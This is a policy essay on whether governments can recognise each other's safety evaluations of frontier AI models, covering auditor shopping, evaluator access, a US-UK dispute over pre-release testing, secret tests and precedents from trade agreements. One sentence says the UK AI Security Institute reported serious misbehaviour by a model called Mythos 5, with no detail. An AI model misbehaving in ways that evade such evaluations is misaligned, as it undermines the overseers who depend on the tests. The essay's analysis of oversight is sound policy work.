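*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the technology trade association NetChoice, argues that companies can't hire auditors who don't exist to apply standards that nobody has written, and that the bill creates no way to develop either. It suggests starting with an independent study and requiring audits only once the foundations are in place. NetChoice has an interest in avoiding audits altogether, and it exaggerates, since auditors already know how to check whether a company has followed its own procedures. But it has a point about standards, because the law refers to "generally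 accepted auditing standards" and none exist specifically for frontier safety, so two honest auditors could examine the same developer to very different depths.

### Developers who shop for a lenient assessor

A developer that can choose its assessor can choose a lenient one, or try several and show the regulator only the best result. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing with each of four assessors, and their decisions are independent. If the developer tries all four, the chance that at least one passes the model is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴).

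Mutual recognition makes this more tempting, because approval from a lenient assessor in one country can give access to the market in all the others. In 2012, for example, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as one that had already harmed patients, and found EU notified bodies willing to take it on. After this and a scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU tightened its supervision of the notified bodies that assess medical devices.

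Under the AI Act, a provider applying to a notified body must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one. Notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they refuse or withdraw, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. These rules deal fairly well with a provider that tries one body after another, but less well with one that knows which body is lenient and goes there first.

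Illinois's rules on fees and financial interests are meant to remove an auditor's reasons to be lenient. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets them as allowing no financial link except payment for the service. But that payment can itself be a strong incentive to be lenient. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from one developer will want the work again next year, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

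In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a stronger remedy in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

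Regulators could pay AI evaluators from a similar fund that developers contribute to. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because only two or three might be able to do a particular biological test, and one of them might have a conflict of interest. Repeating a sample of tests would still work. Regulators could also ask developers to register each outside evaluation before it starts, so that nobody could drop an unfavourable result unnoticed.

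Government institutes don't charge developers fees, but developers can still shop around because access is voluntary. A developer that dislikes a strict institute can stop giving it models. Anthropic left the AI Security Institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1 only weeks after the institute reported serious misbehaviour by Mythos 5, although the White House's policy is a more likely reason.

### What an evaluator needs from the developer

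The evaluator first needs the right version of the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, but according to Ticong, Mythos lets vetted researchers do cyber and biology work that Fable, the public version, blocks. A British tester using Fable as an ordinary customer could learn a lot about its filters, but much less about what the underlying model can do.

Evaluators therefore often need a version of the model with safeguards removed to measure its capabilities, and another with the safeguards it will have on release. They also need the developer's internal records. Test results can show where to look, training records can show whether the model has already seen the test questions, and notes on failed defences can save weeks of work. Ticong reports that Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations the public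 never saw, internal security information, and data on the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

It is easy to underestimate how long an evaluation takes. Suppose a team runs 40 hacking tasks ten times each. Computers can make the 400 attempts in parallel over a weekend, but if a person needs 15 minutes to check each record, checking them all takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. A team that gets the model three days before release will have to rely on an AI grader and a small sample of human checks.

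How much access an evaluator gets depends on where it is and on whose authority it works.

| Evaluator | Basis for access | What has happened | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Agreements with developers, and a security review before release | Agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI | The review covers only closed models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Early versions, safeguards off, internal security information | Developers can refuse, and Washington can ask them to |
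| EU AI Office | Legal power to evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market | Power in force since August 2026 | A developer may not offer the model in the EU |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Negotiation | Got Mythos 5 after months of talks | Did not get Mythos 5.1 at the same time |
| Illinois auditor | State law, from 2028 | Not yet started | Right to company material, but no duty to test the model |

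Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new American agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and updated terms for Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House worked out its review process with the companies in August. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it was unclear whether the government would ever publish the details. If it doesn't, a foreign authority won't know what the review covers.

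Open models avoid most of these problems. Anyone with enough computing power can download one, switch off its safeguards and test it for as long as necessary, as the American and British institutes did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. No government can easily take the model back, though evaluators may still lack the developer's internal records.

### Washington's dispute with London

The British institute began 2026 in an unusually strong position. CEPA, an American think tank, notes that the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview to judge its safety. In April the institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete its test, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

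American policy then became more restrictive. In June the government placed an export control order on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The controls on Fable 5 ended in July. Mythos 5 went only to selected American organisations, but the British institute could still test it.

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. By August, officials were reportedly deciding who could join both companies' restricted-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the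 matter disputed this, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the British institute access. At that stage, this could have been one company's decision about one model, since the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and cited the OpenAI test as evidence that cooperation was continuing.

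Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The American president and the British prime minister met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

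A senior American official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The official's other reason, securing American systems first, could justify a short delay. If a model can find flaws in software that American hospitals use, officials may want the flaws fixed before more people have the model. But that would justify a delay only until the repairs were done, while the developers' nationality would be a reason to put Britain second every time.

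The White House had changed its mind by 11 October, according to the Telegraph. The newspaper's account, as summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), is that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. That date was 17 days after Politico's report, but 40 days after Mythos 5.1 came out.

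The reversal is less secure than it sounds. Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), that developers could now share models early without getting into trouble with the administration. Neither the administration nor the two companies had commented. Developers are still not obliged to share their models, and there appear to be no published terms that would stop the White House from making the same request again.

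### What dependence on the developers' home country means

People drew very different lessons from the dispute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the first refusal "just the start of what is to come" and thought it "unserious" for Britain to build its AI strategy around the institute beyond the next two years. In his view, the US government sees its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The quick reversal counts against the strongest version of his prediction, though the two years have not yet passed.

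Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Such a law would have helped with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic wanted to sell widely, but not much with Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organisations. Britain can't threaten to keep a product off its market if the developer isn't trying to sell it there, and the EU's legal powers have the same weakness.

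Rail authorities are in a much stronger position to get access. A German manufacturer that wants to run a locomotive in Italy has to satisfy the Italian authority, so it has a strong reason to provide documents and test runs. An AI developer's home country can get the model first and influence who sees it next, while the country at risk may have no commercial relationship with the developer. Basing research abroad doesn't necessarily change this. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and DeepMind was among the developers in the Telegraph's report.

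The United States also loses out when it excludes British evaluators. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. CEPA reports that the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025. American users benefited from those fixes as much as British users did.

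This gives Britain some bargaining power, but a country without as strong an institute has less to offer. Kenya, for example, belongs to the International Network and has taken part in joint tests, but it would struggle to persuade the US government that American safety depends on giving Kenya early access. If a recognition scheme let every member use the results but only some members see the models, the others would depend on both the developers' home country and the few institutes with access.

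### Results from secret tests

An authority with access to a model may still not know how another government tested it. The American government has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to CEPA. *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) reported that officials had also briefed developers on a planned order that would give intelligence agencies a role in reviewing models.

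Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. They know things about weapons and enemy methods that developers don't, and publishing a test based on an unrepaired flaw in a military network would reveal the flaw to attackers. But mistakes in a secret test can go unnoticed. In 2024 an ordinary error lowered Singapore's maths score, and the three institutes found it by exchanging code and logs, which they couldn't have done with a classified test.

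Authorities can share different parts of an evaluation with different people. One workable division would be:

| Level | What it contains | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The purpose, model version, overall result, uncertainty and limits | Anyone |
| Confidential | Full logs, prompts, and weaknesses in the safeguards | Regulators with a legal duty of secrecy |
| Inspection only | Secret questions and working attack methods | Named experts, on the evaluator's premises |
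| Classified | Tests that use intelligence | Cleared officials in allied governments |

Arrangements for some of these levels already exist or are on the way. The Canadian institute has proposed what evaluators should publish and what they should withhold. Illinois will let developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and restrict what auditors copy or take away. Britain and Canada intend to use the channels of Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, for sensitive reports.

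Those channels leave out the EU. The AI Security Institute published a joint statement on advanced AI with Germany in June 2026, but Germany isn't in the Five Eyes. If Canada warned Britain about a model on the condition that the details stayed within the Five Eyes, Britain couldn't pass them to Germany or to the EU's AI Office.

Redaction causes a related problem. Under the Illinois bill, the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report and keeps the full version. A foreign authority that relied on the state's acceptance might assume that state officials had read the full report, when they had read much the same document that the developer publishes on its website.

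#### Relying on a method the regulator can't see

A regulator can sensibly use a secret result as a warning. If American officials tell the AI Office that a classified test found a model dangerously good at making pathogens, the Office can ask for stronger safeguards and run its own test. A mistaken warning would cause some delay, but relying on a mistaken secret all-clear might let a dangerous model stay on the market.

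False warnings can still do harm. A government could use one to slow down a foreign competitor, and the developer would struggle to defend itself against a test it couldn't see. In a similar case in 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held that a man whom Britain had refused to admit on security grounds must at least learn the essence of the reasons. A developer fighting an order from the AI Office would probably rely on the same principle, so the Office would need evidence of its own before it could safely restrict a model for long.

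The receiving authority could check a secret test from the outside by, for example, choosing ten open models it has already tested and asking the other government for their classified scores. If the two sets of scores rank the models in roughly the same order, the secret test is probably measuring something similar. A large discrepancy, such as the weakest model ranking first, would need an explanation. This check works better for general hacking ability than for a narrow threat that only the secret test covers.

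The testing government could also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions and marking rules before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different code. An inspector who saw the file later could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the test after seeing the result, but not to judge whether the questions were good.

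An expert with security clearance whom both governments trust could inspect the rest. For an American test, a British official could check the logs and tell other countries whether the method was sound. Those countries would be relying on one person's judgement, but that person would have seen the evidence and had no part in producing it.

### The case for limits, and prospects with China

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten agencies hold the same attack methods and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes the agencies' risks are independent. This is a strong argument against sending working attack methods to every member of a recognition scheme, because most could do their jobs with the score, the limits of the test and a confidential summary.

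The risk of theft is a weaker argument for keeping models from a well-protected institute. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, said in October that AI companies' own security wouldn't stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. If he is right, another secure test site adds little to the danger, and the testers' findings could reduce it. Governments should still hold evaluators to at least the security standard they expect of developers.

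The United States and China each regard the other's AI as a possible threat, so neither is likely to give the other an unreleased model or a classified test. Accreditation for ordinary products has survived their rivalry surprisingly well. Accreditation bodies in both countries signed the ILAC arrangement, so an American importer can rely on an accredited Chinese laboratory's test of a toy. But toy test methods are public and harmless, while the details of some AI tests could help someone attack a power station.

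The Chinese side has shown some interest in cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Its contributors include Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution, but no American frontier developer. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It leaves out military uses, which makes agreement easier but avoids the subject that worries both governments most.

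Sharing warnings is a more realistic first step than sharing test results. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that he could imagine sharing safety warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. In a Cold War precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, without having to reveal how the missiles worked. An AI warning could likewise name the model, the danger and a way to reduce it, without including the questions that exposed the problem. If the model were open, Chinese and American testers could each download it and check the warning.

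## Choosing the form of agreement

A country that receives a warning about a dangerous model doesn't have to act on it. Governments that want a stronger commitment from each other must decide how much to promise, and ambitious agreements can fail. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's assessors for six kinds of product, and half of the agreement never worked. A less ambitious system for sharing chemical test data has lasted more than 40 years.

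The invented British hacking test, in which a model took over a practice network, shows what the EU would be promising under each form of agreement:

| Form, from least to most binding | What the EU would promise about the British test |
|---|---|
| Shared methods | Nothing, although it might run its own test in the same way |
| Unilateral acceptance | To accept the result until it changed its mind, with no promise from Britain |
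| Mutual acceptance of test data | Not to repeat the test, but to draw its own conclusions |
| Recognition of assessors | To treat the British report like one from an evaluator it had chosen |
| Recognition of approvals | To admit any model that Britain had cleared |
| A common international body | To follow a decision that neither side made alone |

### Shared methods and unilateral acceptance

Sharing methods requires only experts who can agree and governments that let them publish. The International Network's best-practice document is an example. It needs no treaty, and every authority stays free to run its own test. But no authority has to use the method, and one that follows it fully can still ignore the others' results.

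A country can also accept foreign results without asking for anything in return. After leaving the EU, Britain designed its own product safety mark, then decided to keep accepting the EU's CE mark for most products indefinitely. This saved importers the cost of a second assessment. The EU made no such concession to British manufacturers. California's clause on federal incident reporting is similar, because the state can adopt federal rules without the federal government's agreement.

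Unilateral acceptance is quick and easy to reverse, so it suits a government that trusts a foreign tester but can't wait for negotiations. But the foreign tester has no obligation to the accepting country. If the AI Security Institute dropped its hacking test or refused to share the logs, the EU would have no grounds for complaint.

### Accepting chemical test data

The OECD's system for chemicals grew out of a fraud. In the 1970s American officials found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories, had invented some of its results. The United States responded with rules on how laboratories plan studies, keep raw data and check their own work. In 1981 OECD countries adopted similar principles and agreed to accept each other's data.

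A study qualifies if it follows an OECD test guideline and comes from a laboratory that a national inspectorate monitors. Experts from other countries periodically evaluate the inspectorates. An authority that receives a qualifying study can't demand a repeat just because the laboratory is abroad, but it can still ask for a different test.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme, which includes this system, saves governments and companies about €309 million a year. That is the organisation's estimate of the value of its own work, and it depends on how many studies companies would otherwise have repeated. But the reasoning is sound, and a similar calculation is possible for AI. Suppose a full hacking evaluation costs €400,000, and another authority can read the logs and check a sample for €40,000. Ten authorities that each ran the test would spend €4 million. If one ran it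 and nine checked its work, they would spend €760,000. (The costs are invented.)

Governments give up very little under this arrangement, which probably explains why it has lasted. But it needs an agreed method, and OECD guidelines usually take years to write. An AI test that was good when the experts began drafting could be too easy by the time they finished. If the method is poor, every member will accept the same misleading data.

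### Six sectors under the 1998 EU-US agreement

The 1998 agreement went further by recognising assessors on both sides, but it left each side's rules unchanged. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* states that it does not entail "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations".

Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, traced what happened to each sector:

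| Sector | Planned trial period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never started |
| Medical devices | 3 years | Never started, and lapsed in 2003 |
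| Inspections of drug factories | 3 years | Never fully started, but a new version has worked since 2017 |

The two sectors still operating in 2016 covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had expected the agreement to help. Telecoms was the easiest sector because manufacturers increasingly built to international standards and equipment had to work together. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 bodies to certify telecoms equipment for Europe. But the EU had begun letting manufacturers declare for themselves that much of this equipment met its rules, so the designated bodies mattered less.

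The boat agreement was workable in principle, but few companies wanted it. American boatbuilders already had subcontracting arrangements with European assessors and preferred to keep them. *Transatlantic MRAs*, which draws lessons from the agreement, notes that such private alternatives are often cheaper and faster than the official route, with equally qualified assessors. The agreement stopped operating in 2006 because the EU had added rules on noise and emissions, which it didn't cover.

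#### Electrical safety

European rules let manufacturers declare their own low-voltage goods safe, so American exporters already had easy access to Europe. But European exporters needed approval through a system run by OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. The agreement was supposed to let European laboratories grant that approval.

The EU passed on applications from laboratories in 15 member states without much review, and most weren't in English. OSHA rejected a number of them because they were incomplete or because of the language. It also insisted on visiting the laboratories, and in October 2000 it began charging for the visits. The agreement said OSHA would rely on European authorities for site visits, so the EU thought the Americans were breaking it.

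A joint committee existed to solve problems like these, but Correia de Brito and colleagues found signs that its members barely cooperated. OSHA had little reason to try harder, because it had to do the extra work and would be blamed for an unsafe product, while European exporters got most of the benefits. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if American testers had to examine many foreign institutes and got little useful evidence in return.

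#### Medical devices

The medical device annex was extensive, with one table running to 21 pages. According to the Federal Register (1998), it covered reports on manufacturers' quality systems and evaluations of devices before sale. The two sides put some devices in different risk classes. Europe also let manufacturers declare that lower-risk devices complied, while the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certified them itself.

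The regulators had three years to build confidence in each other's assessors. They extended this by two years but still didn't finish, and the annex lapsed in 2003. More than a decade later, while the EU and the United States were negotiating a wider trade agreement, ECIPE's *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector* reported that companies were still duplicating clinical trials.

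#### Inspections of drug factories

The original drug annex covered factory inspections, not decisions about which medicines to approve. Even so, the US and the EU couldn't agree on one definition of good manufacturing practice, so they printed both. The FDA wanted to examine each EU country's laws and practices, and to train and inspect alongside that country's officials, but said it hadn't received enough money to do so. One official said the agency had refused to "compromise its mission of protecting health for balance of trade purposes".

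The second attempt began in 2017 with a new annex that let each side use its own test. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU assesses whether the American system is equivalent, and the United States assesses whether each European authority is capable. According to JD Supra, the annex gave the EU until 1 July 2017 to assess the FDA, and the FDA until 1 November to assess at least eight European authorities.

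The FDA could recognise some EU countries before it had finished assessing the others. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) lists Malta among the first countries to qualify, in November 2017. Germany qualified in June 2019, and Slovakia, the last EU country, qualified a month later. If the FDA had waited for all of them, the benefits would have started 20 months later.

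The regulators also had something to gain this time. EU inspectors had made 129 such inspections in the United States in 2016, according to FDAnews' *FDA to recognize GMP inspections from eight EU countries*, and the FDA's commissioner wanted to move inspectors to "higher risk countries". When one side relied on an inspection the other had already done, it could send its own inspectors to a factory neither had seen. Years of joint pilot projects had also let the inspectors watch each other work.

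The US and the EU both kept the right to inspect a factory themselves in exceptional cases. They left some products, such as vaccines, out of the agreement and added veterinary medicines only in 2023. The FDA finished assessing all the EU authorities responsible for veterinary medicines in May 2026. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* mentions similar agreements with Switzerland and Britain.

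Since October 2025, nearly eight years after the new annex took effect, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories in third countries. They decide case by case whether to postpone their own visit. These inspections are the closest parallel to most AI testing, since Britain and the EU would mainly exchange reports on models from the United States and China.

#### What the EU changed afterwards

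The European Commission reviewed its policy in 2004 and decided that agreements to recognise assessors weren't worth pursuing where the underlying rules differed. It preferred agreements based on common rules. The EU and the United States made one that year for marine equipment, covering 49 types of product. It was relatively easy to negotiate because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organisation.

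AI authorities may not need common laws if they only want to exchange measurements, but they do need common test methods. Governments should be cautious about copying other agreements just because many exist. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 worldwide and found that governments rarely report how well these agreements work or whether companies use them.

### Common Criteria and its limit

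IT security is technically closer to AI than lifejackets or drug factories are. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries have agreed to recognise these certificates.

The standard has seven assurance levels. At level 2 the laboratory tests the product and looks at its basic design, while at level 4 it studies the design in much more detail and examines part of the source code. A higher level means a deeper examination, but not necessarily a safer product.

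Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 the general limit has been level 2, rising to level 4 only if the laboratory used a detailed set of requirements and tests that international experts had agreed for that type of product. Above these limits, each country decides for itself. A smaller group of European countries recognised smart card certificates up to level 7, but only from certification bodies that had shown they could do such work.

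The members lowered the general limit partly because two laboratories could both claim level 4 after doing quite different work. A shared list of tests could guarantee comparable results. AI authorities would face the same difficulty if they agreed to recognise every "advanced" evaluation without specifying what the testers had to do.

The arrangement has a drawback for managing catastrophic risks, because recognition is widest for the shallowest examinations and the most dangerous products may need the deepest. Governments might accept each other's tests of a model's chemistry knowledge but still insist on repeating any test of whether it could help make a nerve agent. Accepting the simpler tests would save some money, but it wouldn't free the specialists whose time is scarcest.

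### Recognising approvals

Australia and New Zealand go further than almost any other pair of countries. With some exceptions, shops in either country can sell any product that is legal to sell in the other, even if it doesn't meet their own country's rules. The two governments assume that their laws protect people to a similar degree. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises its government, has found that the arrangement generally works well.

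It works between unusually close neighbours, however, and even they exempt some products. In 2010 they made the exemptions permanent for medicines and other therapeutic goods, hazardous substances, road vehicles, radio devices and gas appliances. These are mostly products that can kill people or disrupt essential services. If Australia won't automatically accept a gas heater from New Zealand, it would be strange for the EU to automatically accept a frontier model from anywhere.

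Recognising other countries' approvals saves the most work, but Britain has no approvals of frontier models to exchange. If several countries introduced licences and recognised each other's, developers could seek out a lenient regulator, as they might a lenient assessor. The other countries would then have to admit any model that regulator licensed or break the agreement.

In 2001, TACD, an alliance of European and American consumer organisations, objected to this kind of recognition. Its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* argued that mutual recognition should never apply to product approvals, because this meant "impermissible transfers of domestic regulatory authority to foreign regulators or private entities". Citizens can't vote out a foreign government that approves a dangerous product.

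TACD also warned that such agreements could tie countries' rules and procedures together and make them harder to improve. That applies to AI tests too. If ten countries have promised to accept a particular hacking test, a country that develops a better one may have to persuade the other nine before requiring it. TACD's objection about accountability is much weaker against sharing data, because each government still decides what to do about the results and can answer for that decision at home.

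### A common international body

An AI agency with powers like those of the EU's rail agency would need a treaty, money, testers, and access to models that companies and governments may not want to share.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The new agency would certify national regulators' systems and monitor whether countries regulate frontier AI properly, but the regulators would still deal with the companies. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA helps countries use radiation in medicine.

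A second agreement would give countries a reason to join, because only those with a certified system could import the most advanced AI chips. The paper argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear materials. Each nuclear good on the suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies.

Such an agency could examine tests that rival countries would not trust from one another, and it would save small countries from judging every institute themselves. But it would need the cooperation of the United States and China, which develop most of the models. The proposal also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. If developers could train dangerous models on ordinary chips, a threat to withhold the best chips would matter less. Building these institutions could take decades,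 according to the paper, which suggests starting with the network of safety institutes.

### What developers and researchers have proposed

In March 2024, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* called for outside tests of the models that need the most computing power. One of its aims was to let countries develop shared standards and experiment with mutual recognition agreements. The company expected testing to eventually become a legal requirement, but thought nobody yet knew which standards to use.

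It proposed two stages. Every developer in the scheme would first run fast automated tests that covered many risks and were designed to accept some false alarms rather than miss a problem. If these found a possible problem, experts would examine the model more thoroughly. The first stage would be much easier to recognise abroad because another laboratory could rerun the same software, whereas the second would depend more on the experts' skill.

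Anthropic would benefit from fewer repeated tests, so its support for recognition isn't surprising. It gave a better argument for keeping the set of required tests small, which was that a scheme too expensive for small companies would strengthen the large ones. But it didn't want every test to be international. It wrote that some national security questions are classified, so "only certain governments are able to effectively evaluate them". A mutual recognition agreement that covered only the unclassified tests would fit this position.

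Countries have other reasons to keep testing at home. The FDA has a duty to protect patients, and CEPS wants an AI Office that doesn't depend on developers' claims. These reasons don't rule out using foreign evidence, but they count against letting a country's own testers disappear, because without them the country couldn't tell a good foreign report from a bad one.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) would have the institutes help write the standards first, and compares three groups in which they could do it:

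- The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mainly rich democracies including the United States and the EU, could work quickly and had plenty of expertise. The paper thinks they could agree on safety thresholds, but expects other countries, especially China, to question their legitimacy.
- The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories, could start with less sensitive subjects, such as plans for responding to incidents. This might build trust, but would need strong political support and would mostly exclude other countries.
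- The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have much broader membership. Their AI committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers in 2024. However, they work slowly and normally revise standards only every five years.

The paper suggests using all three groups for different standards. This is sensible, although the first group's task has become harder since 2024. The White House's temporary objection to British testing showed that governments in the same group may not share models, let alone agree on how much risk is tolerable. The paper also notes that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to set standards. None of the three groups would oblige a country to accept another country's test.

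### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 political leaders asked for something more ambitious. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission. The 21 September list doesn't include the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan.

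The signatories want mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They call on governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other, and ensure every region has access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models reach certain capability levels.

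"Explore" is a cautious verb, and the statement gives the institution no budget, deadline or power to stop a release. It also doesn't say whether countries should accept each other's evaluations, but a body that could verify results would have to decide this, because its members would need to know whether they could still demand their own tests.

### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to do

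Seven weeks later, on 9 November, leaders met at the Élysée Palace and by video. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine countries signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. France published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

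The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The declaration gives the International Network a role in making methods and results more comparable. Signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols and results.

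This would let a Norwegian official compare a British and a Japanese report to see whether the testers had used the same version of a model. But each signatory would presumably decide which findings are sensitive, and the most important parts of a hacking test are often the ones an evaluator wants to hide.

Developers promised to support qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. A company could probably satisfy this by continuing as before. Developers also made a more specific promise to have ways to shut models down, including during training.

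The Paris signatories don't have to accept each other's results, or even explain why they want to repeat a test. By contrast, Correia de Brito and colleagues examined 99 regional trade agreements and found that nearly half encouraged countries to accept each other's conformity assessments. Many of those required a country to give its reasons if it refused. With a similar clause, the Paris signatories would have taken on little extra obligation and would have learned which differences in method were causing the most repeated work.

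*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the criticism in its title to the French group CeSIA, and notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States didn't sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

The criticism is fair, but binding limits might have produced a shorter list of signatories. A bigger problem for recognition is that Britain signed only the Paris Declaration, while the president of the European Commission signed only the Call for Control. Neither document therefore commits both sides in the example of a British report reaching the EU's AI Office.

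### Small countries and countries without an institute

Most countries will never test every frontier model themselves. What they could get from an agreement depends on whether they have testers of their own:

| Form | Small country with an institute | Country without an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Can influence the methods and learn from larger institutes | Gets free guidance but may have nobody to use it |
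| Unilateral acceptance | Saves work, but its own results may count nowhere else | Can start immediately, with no say over the tests |
| Mutual acceptance of test data | Other countries must take its results seriously | Gets results it couldn't produce, but needs staff to interpret them |
| Recognition of assessors | Gains status if it passes the assessment, at some expense | Can use the approved assessors but has little influence over who they are |
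| Recognition of approvals | Gives up the power to refuse a model | Must live with decisions made elsewhere |
| A common international body | May get a vote and access to shared tests | May get the same, but could face penalties if it can't regulate AI |

The penalties in the last row could be severe. Under the proposed chip agreement, a poor country with no certified system for regulating frontier AI couldn't import advanced chips, even if it only wanted them for hospitals or weather forecasts. The agency would have to help poor countries build such systems so that they don't lose access to chips for lack of money.

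Older arrangements are more accommodating to these countries. Common Criteria lets a country recognise certificates without being able to issue them. Britain chose this status in 2019, when it stopped issuing certificates but continued to accept them. The OECD opened its chemicals system to non-members, and India, Brazil and South Africa have joined. A newcomer has to accept other countries' data while it is still building its own inspectorate, and the others accept its data only after evaluating that inspectorate. This is unequal, but it gives the newcomer useful evidence from the start and a clear route to full membership.

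Small countries would also do better with one agreement among many countries than with a series of bilateral ones. Ten countries would need 45 bilateral agreements to cover every pair. Correia de Brito and colleagues say that negotiating and maintaining such agreements takes a lot of time from specialists, senior officials and ministers. Britain could perhaps staff nine sets of talks, but Kenya would probably have to choose two or three partners, which might prefer to negotiate with other countries.

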